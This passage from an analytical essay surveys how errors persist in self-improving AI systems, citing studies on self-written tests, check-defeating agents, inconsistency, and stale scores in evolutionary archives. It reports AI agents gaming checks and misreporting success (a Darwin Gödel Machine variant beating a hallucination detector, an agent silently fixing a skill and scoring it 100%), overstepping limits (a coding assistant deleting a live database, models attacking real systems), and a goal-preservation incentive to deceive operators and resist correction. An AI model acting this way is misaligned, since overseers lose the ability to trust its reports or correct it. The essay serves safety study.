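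Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that the range of possible rewards determines whether an idealised agent avoids its own death or seeks it. A dead agent collects nothing, which amounts to a reward of 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a wireheaded agent that gives itself the maximum reward would lose all its future reward by dying. If they run from −1 to 0, it would lose nothing, because the maximum reward is also 0.

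An agent that is about to edit itself into a state of inert bliss could still be dangerous beforehand. Until it makes the edit, it is as capable as ever. If it cares how long the bliss will last, it has a reason to set up defences first, because it won't be able to defend itself afterwards.

These agents are idealised and would need unlimited computing power. If a present-day agent gave itself perfect marks and stopped working, its developers would soon notice and restore an earlier version. Measurement errors are more likely to last in agents that keep working.

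### How the Darwin Gödel Machine beat a check

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each new agent on programming problems instead. It keeps an archive of every agent that still runs and can still edit code. It picks each new agent's parent from this archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.

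After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, while the original solved 20%. Much of this gain was genuine, since the same agent also scored 28.9% on a different benchmark, compared with the original's 14.2%.

The researchers also tried using the system to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. One version scored highly by defeating the check that detected hallucinations, without fixing the problem. Nobody could have known this from the score alone. Lenat had the same trouble with Eurisko's H59, because he couldn't tell from its near-perfect rating how H59 had earned it.

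Zhang and colleagues keep a record of every change, so a person can trace how a version got its score. They also left the archive and the selection of parents outside the system's control. For future systems, they suggest exploring a part that can evaluate and halt the rest but that the system can't modify.

The design could also mislead its makers even if no agent beats a check. It relies on the assumption that an agent that solves programming problems better will also be better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites evidence that a self-modifying agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of the agents it produces. It also describes STOP, a system whose self-improved method of improvement helped when run on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A system that chooses parents by their own scores may therefore pick the wrong ones.

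### Tests the system writes itself

A system that writes its own tests can misjudge its success without bypassing any safeguard. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a weak program for playing an Atari game and had them rewrite it over ten rounds. In each round, the model could edit both the program and the tests it used to judge the program. The researchers separately scored the programs in games the model never saw, under slightly different conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous move.

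In a test of seven models on five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored 1.00 on the model's own tests but 0 in the hidden games, where random play scores 68.4.

Some of the models never found a good strategy. Others found one and then lost it through later edits. In one run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%.

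This can happen without cheating. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the ball in Breakout always moves at the same speed. It will write a program and a test that both assume this, and the program will pass. *AEVAL* (2026) reports a related case from a commercial product. An agent was testing a skill, a set of instructions that a developer had written for it, and the first run failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent quietly repaired the skill, ran it again and gave it 100% on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. Developers' changes to that product go straight to users, so any fault the tester hides reaches them too.

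Guo and colleagues tried making the models' own tests stricter. On Breakout, forbidding a model to weaken its tests lowered the final score for four of six models, and so did requiring each program to beat a trivial baseline. Neither rule checks whether the new program is better than the one it replaces.

Their remedy, called SEAL, does check this. The new program and the current one both play a fixed set of hidden games. If the current program scores b and the new one scores c, the system accepts the change when

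c ≥ b − δ,

where δ is a small allowance. Otherwise it restores the old program and the old tests together. The model learns only whether its change passed. Final scores on Breakout rose for all six models, and Gemini-3-Flash improved the most, from 7.9 to 30.0. When the researchers let the models see the hidden scores, the average for one of them, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, was 12.7 instead of 35.1, though its results varied a lot between runs.

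Some of the benefit may come simply from keeping good versions. In a smaller comparison with the same number of attempts for each method, programs averaged 7.7 points without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that relied on the model's own tests but restored the old version after a failure reached 13.9. But in the main experiment, that gate did worse than SEAL with every model that finished in time.

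The case for outside evidence also has some mathematics behind it. Let α be the chance that a system rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. If the system relies only on evidence it can see, Guo and colleagues show that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures how different harmless and harmful changes look from the inside, from 0 (identical) to 1 (never confused). If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, however carefully the system weighs its evidence. If the two kinds of change look very different, the limit hardly matters, so self-written tests can still be useful.

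Hidden tests can also give wrong results. SEAL once accepted a change that raised the score on its hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2, while performance in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that passing a test with an allowance doesn't prove steady improvement. Reusing a hidden test also needs separate justification, because each result gives the system a little information about the test.

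*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, an agent that edits its own weights overnight and tests each edit before keeping it. The edited copy and the previous night's version do the same tasks from the same random starting points. The agent then sees the difference in their performance with its margin of error, and any difference within two standard errors is labelled as noise. One night the agent edited the wrong place, then got the sign of its edit wrong, and then corrected the sign. It submitted the change only after five clear tests and a confirmation. The wrong sign used up only some testing time, whereas the same kind of mistake ruined a GPT-2 training run at OpenAI.

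### Why a damaged yardstick makes later errors worse

A measurement error affects how the system handles every later error. In the earlier example, a test that caught 99 of every 100 breaking changes gave a system a 95% chance of getting through 500 changes. Suppose change 100 damages the test so that it passes everything. With a 1% risk per change, the chance of getting through the remaining 400 is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%.

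When a faulty measure of success stops a system from removing its ability errors, it also stops the system from removing goal errors. The system may then break down, as some people expect careless systems to do, but its goal may change first. If each change has a 0.5% chance of altering the goal and a 1% chance of breaking the system, the goal changes first about a third of the time.

Partial damage to the test is even more dangerous. If the test has lost only its check on permissions, it will still catch errors that reduce the system's ability but miss errors that weaken its restraint.

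A system also has trouble fixing its own measure of success, because it uses that measure to judge the fix. Suppose one of the Atari-playing programs scores 1.00 on the model's own tests, and the model then writes more realistic tests on which the program scores 0.40. If the system keeps whatever scores highest, it will discard the better tests. Running the same saved versions through both sets of tests, as Pu and colleagues suggest, would show that the measure had changed, but not which tests are right. To find that out, somebody has to check the program against something the system didn't write, such as its results in actual use.

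## Erratic behaviour and uneven loss of ability

A self-made change can leave a system's goal and tests intact but make its behaviour erratic, so that it does the same job well on one attempt and badly on the next. Statisticians distinguish this from a steady lean in one direction by splitting a system's average squared error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around that average.

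Suppose two agents each have to pay invoices of $100. One always pays $110, while the other pays $90 half the time and $110 half the time. Both are wrong by $10 every time, so both have an average squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The second agent's mistakes cancel out over many invoices, but they wouldn't if it were measuring doses of a drug.

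A goal error usually appears as bias, because a system with a wrong aim keeps pushing results in the same direction. However, ignorance can also cause bias, as when a student always gives the same wrong date for a battle.

### Long plans and single slips

Erratic behaviour gives people some protection against long schemes. If all 20 steps of a plan have to go right, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 90% reliability it succeeds only 12% of the time, though it would still complete 81% of two-step plans.

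A single slip may be enough to cause a destructive act. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a slip, 63% of runs of 1,000 actions will contain at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent. If errors came in bursts of ten at the same overall rate, only about 10% of runs would contain any, but those runs would go very badly.

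Real AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, though researchers disagree about the pattern. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent faces the same risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the risk per minute probably declines as a task goes on.

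Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this. If half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half 10%, the average success rate is 24% lower for two-hour tasks than for one-hour tasks, but only 12% lower for six-hour tasks than for five-hour ones. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so the risk seems to decline even though it is constant within every task.

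Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of this drop. A short test can therefore overestimate how well a model will do the same steps in a longer job.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Compounding that rate predicts 33.0% for tasks four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. The suggested explanation is that agents tend to persist in their mistakes. However, the average for all ten models tested fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a much smaller drop than compounding predicts. The 20-step calculation is therefore a rough guide at best.

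The protection is also easy to remove. If an agent that is 90% reliable on each step can notice a failed step and retry it once, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the 20-step plan rises from 12% back to 82%. This works only if the agent can detect its failures and they do no lasting damage.

Voting can help where the agent can't tell whether a step has failed. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

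1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, this is 99.86%, which would raise the chance of completing the 20-step plan to 97%. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error, using fairly small models. But it was carrying out steps that people had already defined, so the result doesn't show that it could devise a long plan itself.

Voting also protects against single slips. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, a one-in-a-thousand slip becomes roughly a one-in-a-million slip, provided that the votes are independent. But voting also reinforces the model's existing tendencies, including wrong ones. A model that chooses the wrong one of two options 60% of the time will choose it 77% of the time if the required lead is three votes. Developers who want agents to finish long tasks have good reason to add retries and voting. These make an agent safer if its goals are good, but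 they also make an agent with bad goals more effective at pursuing them.

### How *The Hot Mess of AI* measured inconsistency

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether very capable AI systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to behave in ways that serve no goal. It measures how much of the error in AI systems comes from bias and how much from variance.

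They gave models the same question or task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the software problems in SWE-bench, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They then calculated

error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

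adding up both quantities over all the questions. A score of 0 means that a model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction.

In the multiple-choice tests, the models gave a probability for each answer, so the researchers used a version of the split designed for probabilities:

Error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

In this formula, y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities from one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average over all attempts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of a task's automatic checks each attempt passed and compared that record with one in which every check passed.

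Their most consistent finding was that the share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing incoherence in most of the models.

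Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall than smaller ones. Their mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. In a survey, one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and other groups ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

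Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging is harder with actions, because an agent usually can't repeat an action such as sending an email and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary they later revised, they gave the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. They still recommended more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals, because greater ability removes the bias that comes from failing to learn the training objective but not the bias that comes from a wrong objective.

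### What the critics said

A forum user called RobertM objected, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the everyday meaning of "incoherent" is misleading here. The paper measures the share of error due to variance, not the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though it might be very good at achieving its goals. A broken program would count as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer.

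This criticism seems right, and the arithmetic for a single pass-or-fail check strengthens it. If a model passes with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so variance accounts for a fraction p of the total error. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% therefore goes from 10% to 90% incoherent, even though it has become far more reliable and only its remaining failures are harder to predict.

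One of the researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. He suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and its summary is more careful.

RobertM also disputed the emphasis on larger models being less coherent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Incoherence did rise with size in the imitation experiment, but he argued that the small models were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias tells us little about a capable system with a wrong goal. The researchers replied that size at least doesn't reliably make errors more coherent, a weaker claim that their results support.

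The link between longer reasoning and more varied answers may have another explanation. For some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible. The link would then come from the questions, even if reasoning for longer did nothing to make the model erratic. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

The theoretical argument for expecting incoherence is less convincing. Hägele and colleagues point out that almost none of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to pursuing a fixed objective. The same is true of writing grammatical English, which training produces without much trouble. Companies are also training agents on long tasks, which require keeping to an objective.

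The study's main limitation for self-improving AI is that it kept each model fixed. An agent that can edit itself can turn variance into bias. Suppose an agent misreads the rule "archive old customer files" as "delete old customer files" on one night in a thousand. If it only acts on the misreading, it deletes one night's files and will probably read the rule correctly the next night. But if it is tidying its instructions that night and writes down the misreading, it will delete files every night from then on. To anyone measuring the new version, it will seem to be steadily pursuing a wrong aim, though the error began as an accident.

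### Are newer models more consistent?

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service tasks and general research tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. They scored consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task that a model always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes three times out of five scores 0.04.

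Consistency remained low in all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers how well a model handles reworded instructions and judges its own chances of success, improved only slightly over the two years, and mostly in customer service. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. This agrees with the finding that greater size doesn't eliminate inconsistency. However, the consistency score counts reliable success and reliable failure equally, so it doesn't show whether the failures had a common direction.

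Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable, and the newest models broke far fewer of the customer-service rules. Serious violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### Are erratic faults easier to find?

Erratic behaviour is easy to detect. If a system gives two different answers to the same question, at least one is usually wrong, and an engineer can see the disagreement without knowing the right answer. Customers also notice when an agent approves a refund on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday. Comparing answers does not reveal an error that the system makes every time.

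But erratic faults are harder to catch before anyone gets hurt. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated attempts but only 12 of them every time. A single attempt at each task can't show which 12 the agent passes reliably. If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of missing it in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding a one-in-a-thousand fault with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests. An engineer who sees the fault once may also be unable to reproduce it.

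Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expected testing to slow self-improvement, because checking that failures are rare could take thousands or millions of tests for each new version. This is reassuring only if developers always wait for the results, and they can instead install the new version without knowing how often it fails.

Inconsistency also makes it hard to tell whether a change helped. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points in an agent's benchmark score typically takes about 9 runs of each version, and detecting 1 point takes 36. With the most consistent agent in that study, 8 runs would be enough to detect 1 point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which scores from single runs on SWE-bench varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, as much as many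 improvements that developers report.

Suppose a self-improving system tests ten candidates once each and installs the winner. The figures in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs of the same agent. Even if all ten candidates are equally good, the winner would score about 2.3 points above their average. The system would then record an improvement that hadn't happened and keep any harmless-looking side effects of the winning change.

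The winner may also look better than it is because it broke the rules. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the highest-scoring attempts at a coding task broke the rules disproportionately often, and recommends auditing candidates before ranking them. Repeating the test would make the choice depend less on luck, but it wouldn't remove an advantage gained by breaking the rules.

Good behaviour can also be due to chance. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises, in some cases after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. One model stopped when it realised they were real, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points. Anthropic had seen no sign of such serious misbehaviour in its tests before release.

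Whether inconsistency helps people find a fault depends on how often the fault appears and how much harm it does. Users will soon notice if an agent misfiles one document in ten, but if it wipes a disk once in 10,000 runs, they probably won't find out until it has wiped one. A consistent fault is easier to find in advance if the tests include the situation that triggers it, because one attempt is enough. If the tests leave that situation out, repeating them won't reveal the fault.

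### Losing judgement but keeping the power to act

A change can also damage some of a system's abilities much more than others. For example, an agent that collects unpaid bills might look up addresses, write letters, file claims in court, and read replies to work out whether a debt is really owed. If it retrains itself to work faster and gets worse at understanding the replies, it could file claims against people who have already paid or who have died. The agent is less capable than before, but it can still do harm because it has kept its ability to find people and file claims against them.

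The danger depends on which ability is lost, as it did with the server agent that shortened its memory file. Here the lost ability was judgement, and a single score for overall ability wouldn't show that.

Self-improvement is likely to be uneven even when it works. Turchin pointed out that an AI has little reason to improve abilities that don't serve its goal. An AI that makes paperclips might become very good at running factories but no better at writing poetry. Self-improvement might also begin in a system that is exceptionally good at writing code but has little general intelligence. He considered such a system extremely dangerous because it couldn't model people or understand their goals.

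This is plausible for harm that requires only technical skill, such as breaking into computers. But deceiving people, recruiting them and predicting when they will intervene require some understanding of people, so a system that lacks it should be easier to catch. Turchin's own example of a lopsided self-improver was Eurisko, which posed no threat outside the computer it ran on. The danger is greatest when the system already has broad access to the world, because it then has less need to persuade anyone.

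Some evidence suggests that judgement can lag behind other abilities. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were. Newer models completed more of the general research tasks but were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse. This matters if a system asks for human help only when its confidence in its work is low. People may give it harder jobs as its other skills improve, even if it has become no better at judging when to stop.

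Safeguards inside a system can fail in the same way. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant argued that a safe design should be robust to three changes in ability. It should stay safe if the whole system becomes more capable, fail gracefully if it becomes less capable, and stay safe if one part becomes more capable than another. He called the last of these "robustness to relative scale".

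His example of relative scale was an AI with a planner that suggests plans and a checker that looks for problems in them. If the planner improves and the checker doesn't, the planner may start to find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A faster planner can also get more harmful plans past an imperfect checker by submitting more of them. An engineer who tested the checker alone would find that it worked as well as before.

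Damage to the checker has a similar effect. A self-improving system might shrink both parts to save computing time, and the planner might lose less ability than the checker. The system's output could even go up, because the checker would reject fewer plans.

Garrabrant's example of a loss of ability is also worrying. In it, an AI predicts how people would react to a plan and acts only if they would approve. If its predictions are accurate, it does only what people would accept. But if its predictions get worse, and it builds each one on others, the errors can multiply until it is in effect pursuing some arbitrary goal. The loss of ability then has the same result as an error in the AI's goal, even though its rule of seeking approval hasn't changed.

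A participant in the discussion of Garrabrant's argument was less worried about losses of ability, because developers can check that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. The participant also thought that one small training step would rarely make a new version much better than the version checking it. These replies are sensible for a system that people train and test in stages, but less reassuring for one that changes itself hundreds of times. Small differences between the planner and the checker can add up, and a test of the checker may be out of date after the next change. Developers would have to test the two against each other after every change and hold back improvements to the planner whenever the checker fell behind.

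## Errors that make the system harder to correct

A fault does less harm if people can undo it quickly. A person or a monitoring system has to notice the fault, a working repair has to exist, and the repair has to replace the running version. A self-inflicted error can prevent any of these steps.

The agent that shortened its memory file and then deleted a company's backups broke two of these steps. It lost the instruction to log its deletions, which kept staff from noticing them, and it deleted the backups staff would have used to repair the damage. Staff might still find out and put the missing instructions back into the file. If the agent shortens the file again that night, the repair won't last, which breaks the third step too.

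Correction needs all three steps, so improving a strong one achieves little while another is weak. Suppose people notice 36% of faults, can repair 90% of those, and every repair takes effect. They then correct about 32% of all faults. Repairing every fault they notice would raise this only to 36%, while noticing 90% of faults would raise it to 81%.

### Agents that could repair faults but missed them

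In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured noticing and repairing separately. AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games and managing the number of servers behind an online service, and improved them over several rounds. The programs then ran without the agents. The agents had been told to include checks on the programs' own assumptions, and some of the programs contained them. The researchers changed the environment in ways that left each task possible, and counted a failure whenever a program's performance fell below half its usual level.

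The checks that OpenAI's Codex wrote missed between 52% and 89% of the failures in four of the five kinds of task, but caught all eight failures in the fifth. One of its programs played Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. The program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. After a change that made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never produced a result, and the program kept playing without rescuing anyone or raising an alarm.

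Codex could usually repair these failures. When the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, it fixed 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm. It also fixed all 92 such failures in server management and in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps.

The missed alarms therefore greatly reduced the programs' totals. In replays of ten-day Seaquest runs with a change in the first few days, the programs achieved 35% of their normal total if nobody called the agent, and 46% if their own checks could call it. A perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point. A separate monitor, which learned what normal runs look like, raised the total to 81%. However, it also went off in 69% of the Seaquest cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked.

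Codex's programs caught far more failures when its instructions included a paragraph explaining that a failed check was the only thing that would call it back. Its new Seaquest programs missed 6% of failures with the paragraph and 69% without it. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of their AppWorld failures.

These failures began with changes to the environment, not with the agents' own edits. Five of the changes caused nearly two-thirds of the Seaquest failures, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. But the agents improved the programs in a typical way. They kept a new version if it did the task better, and nothing rewarded them for writing good checks.

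### A shortcut that became unsafe

A fault can also persist after tests have revealed it and a repair exists. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with programs that need permission for their actions. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run, and were told to preserve every permission rule. In each generation a model proposed two new versions, and each had to pass tests before it could replace the current one. The researchers recorded what each program did, so a program couldn't pass by hiding an unauthorised action or refusing every request.

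The original program checked its permission before every action. The experiment counted a full check as 12 cost units and the action itself as 1, so ten actions used 130 units. A program could use fewer by storing the result of the first check and then checking only whether the permission's version number had changed, which counted as 1 unit. Ten actions would then use about 32 units. This was safe as long as anything that cancelled a permission also changed its version number.

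After four generations, the researchers introduced rules that broke this assumption. In one task, a permission now depended on another permission further up a chain, as a contractor's pass might be valid only while the employee who sponsored it works at the company. Cancelling the upstream permission didn't change the version number of the permission below it, so programs that relied on that number kept acting without permission.

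Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol optimised, 22 became unsafe. The original program still checked every time, so it stayed correct in all 72 runs (24 for each of three models). Like the purchasing agent that rounded prices down, the optimised programs contained a shortcut that did no harm until conditions changed.

### Old scores that kept unsafe programs running

The unsafe programs were easy to repair. When the system kept editing the current program and tested it under the new rules, every run was safe by the next generation.

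Many self-improving systems instead keep an archive of old versions and choose among them by score. When the system in the experiment used scores from before the rule change, the 22 unsafe programs kept their high rankings and ran for all six remaining generations, a total of 132 unsafe generations. In 123 of these, the model had just proposed a version that passed the current tests.

Retesting the version the model would edit next didn't help, because the system still used the old scores to decide what to run. Retesting candidates before running them ended the unsafe actions on the main tests, even when the model was editing an unsafe version.

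Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 48 longer runs with existing software for self-improvement. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code, and the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that manage its archive, which do not refresh old scores when the tests change. In 22 of the 48 runs, old scores kept unsafe programs running even though the archive contained a correct program.

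In one of these runs, the third edit introduced the shortcut. It scored 0.108 under the old rules but would have scored 0 under the new ones. The archive already held correct versions from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but the system kept selecting the third until the experiment stopped at 100 edits. When the researchers updated the scores in a copy of the run, the system switched to the thirteenth before the model had written any new code.

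Updating the scores made all 48 runs correct on the main tests. On separate tests with new combinations of events, 3 runs were still unsafe after 60 edits, compared with 25 when the system used old scores. One of the unsafe programs stored a permission for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated that number, which made an outdated permission for request B look current.

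### When every replacement fails

An acceptance test is supposed to keep bad versions out, but rejecting new versions does nothing about a bad one that is already running. Let w be the current program, and let A be the set of programs that pass the tests, out of w and the two new proposals. Much of the experiment used this rule:

next program = the best program in A, if any program passes

next program = w, if none does

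When A is empty, the second line keeps running the current program, w, even though the tests have just rejected it. Since w is one of the three candidates, A can be empty only if w has failed too. The line seems cautious because it avoids replacing w with another program that has failed.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to repair each of 42 programs that had become unsafe under unchanged rules. Both proposed repairs failed in 6 of GPT's cases and 8 of Sonnet's. In all 14 cases, the rule left the unsafe program running, while restoring the original program ended the unsafe behaviour.

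The same problem could last much longer with a weaker model. In another experiment, unsafe programs ran for 346 generations in total after full testing had begun. Each time, the tests had rejected the running program, but the system ran the same code again. All but one of these generations came from Qwen3 Coder, whose proposed replacements were usually unsafe too.

The version the model edits also matters. Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder had six generations to repair the same 42 programs, with the rule above deciding what ran. When they worked from the faulty code, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with 1 when they worked from the original. Qwen accounted for most of this difference. The stronger models had less need to start from the original. Working from the faulty code, GPT repaired all 42 programs and Sonnet repaired 41.

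Even a system that is good at repairing itself needs a safe program to run while it works on the repair. In the repair experiment, if the system restored the original program whenever every candidate failed, the running program was correct in all 252 generations. If it kept the faulty program instead, the running program was correct in 140 of 252 generations with the three weaker models, and in 245 with GPT.

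An earlier version also needs to be retested before the system is rolled back to it. In each run of the experiment with the rule change, the researchers looked at the newest version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these 72 versions were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. Sometimes no earlier version is valid. In a further 24 runs, the researchers required a receipt for each action, which made every existing version invalid, including the original. The safe choice then was to pause until a new version passed, which took one generation in 23 runs and two in the other.

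### What full checking cost

Strict testing did not prevent useful improvement. The largest experiment had 288 runs of 12 generations each, on tasks involving login sessions, file access, tool-use approval, and user consent. When the system ran the full tests from the beginning, all 288 final programs were correct, and on average they cost 43% less to run than the originals. When full testing began only in the fourth generation, costs fell by 61%, but just 193 of the programs were correct.

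Some of that extra saving came from skipping necessary checks. In the consent task, 60 of the 61 changes that turned a safe program into an unsafe one also made it cheaper, so a system that chose the cheapest passing program would have favoured those changes.

The 43% saving doesn't account for testing. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next one replaces it, testing uses up more than the improvement saves. At 100 batches per version, the overall saving is about 37%.

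### Why the safest model varied

No model was safest in every experiment:

| Model | After the rule change (24 runs each) | Under unchanged rules: unsafe at some point (66 runs each) | Under unchanged rules: unsafe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None unsafe, but many failed to do permitted work | 39 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder | All correct | 45 | 33 |

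In the 66 runs under unchanged rules, the system never ran an unsafe program from GPT, yet GPT did worst after the rule change. A better optimiser may find more checks that are unnecessary under present conditions, and so depend more on those conditions. In the consent task, GPT's correct programs cut costs by 76% and Qwen's by 25%, which fits this explanation. But Sonnet's saved as much as GPT's, and its mistakes after the rule change were the safer kind. In a third task, which used the existing permission engine Casbin, old scores preserved unsafe programs with Sonnet instead. The result evidently depends on the shortcut as well as the model's skill.

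Sonnet's results also show why a final check isn't enough. All 66 of its programs under unchanged rules were correct at the end, but 39 of the runs included unsafe actions along the way.

The experiments assume that the original program is correct, the tests are sound, and people have written down the rules. Zhang and colleagues found no clear increase in unauthorised actions as customer-service AI agents evolved.

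The editing models never changed themselves, and nothing in the experiments resisted repair. The models followed instructions to preserve the rules, and the unsafe programs had no goals to defend. The faults lasted because of how the system kept its scores and chose its programs. Engineers can prevent this kind of persistence by changing a few lines of ordinary code, but a system that resisted repair would be harder to correct.

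### Why a mistaken goal could become permanent

Omohundro's argument that capable systems protect their goals also applies to mistaken goals. Suppose a maintenance system's goal changes by accident from reducing the number of faults to reducing the number of faults reported. If engineers restored the old goal, the system would look for faults and report them, which is a worse outcome under the new goal. The system therefore has a reason to interfere with every step of the correction. It could conceal the change, damage the saved copy of its old goal, or reinstate the new goal after the engineers leave.

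*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes the same incentive in a system whose operators gave it the wrong goal. Such a system might deceive or manipulate them to stop them from changing that goal. Everitt and colleagues consider it necessary for harmless self-modification that a system judge every change by its current utility function. This preserves a mistaken goal as well as a good one.

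Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to correct such errors. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI will fix whatever counts as a flaw by its existing standards. It might even remove a trait that people value, such as something like human curiosity, and replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

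All this assumes that the system has a goal that extends beyond its current task, understands that people may change it, and has some way to stop them. It is unclear how many current agents meet the first condition.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

Some researchers hoped to avoid the conflict by making an AI uncertain about its goal. If the AI knows that people understand what they want better than it does, an order to stop is evidence that stopping is better, which gives the AI a reason to obey.

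Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a single programming error can remove this reason. In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth

2 − 52θ,

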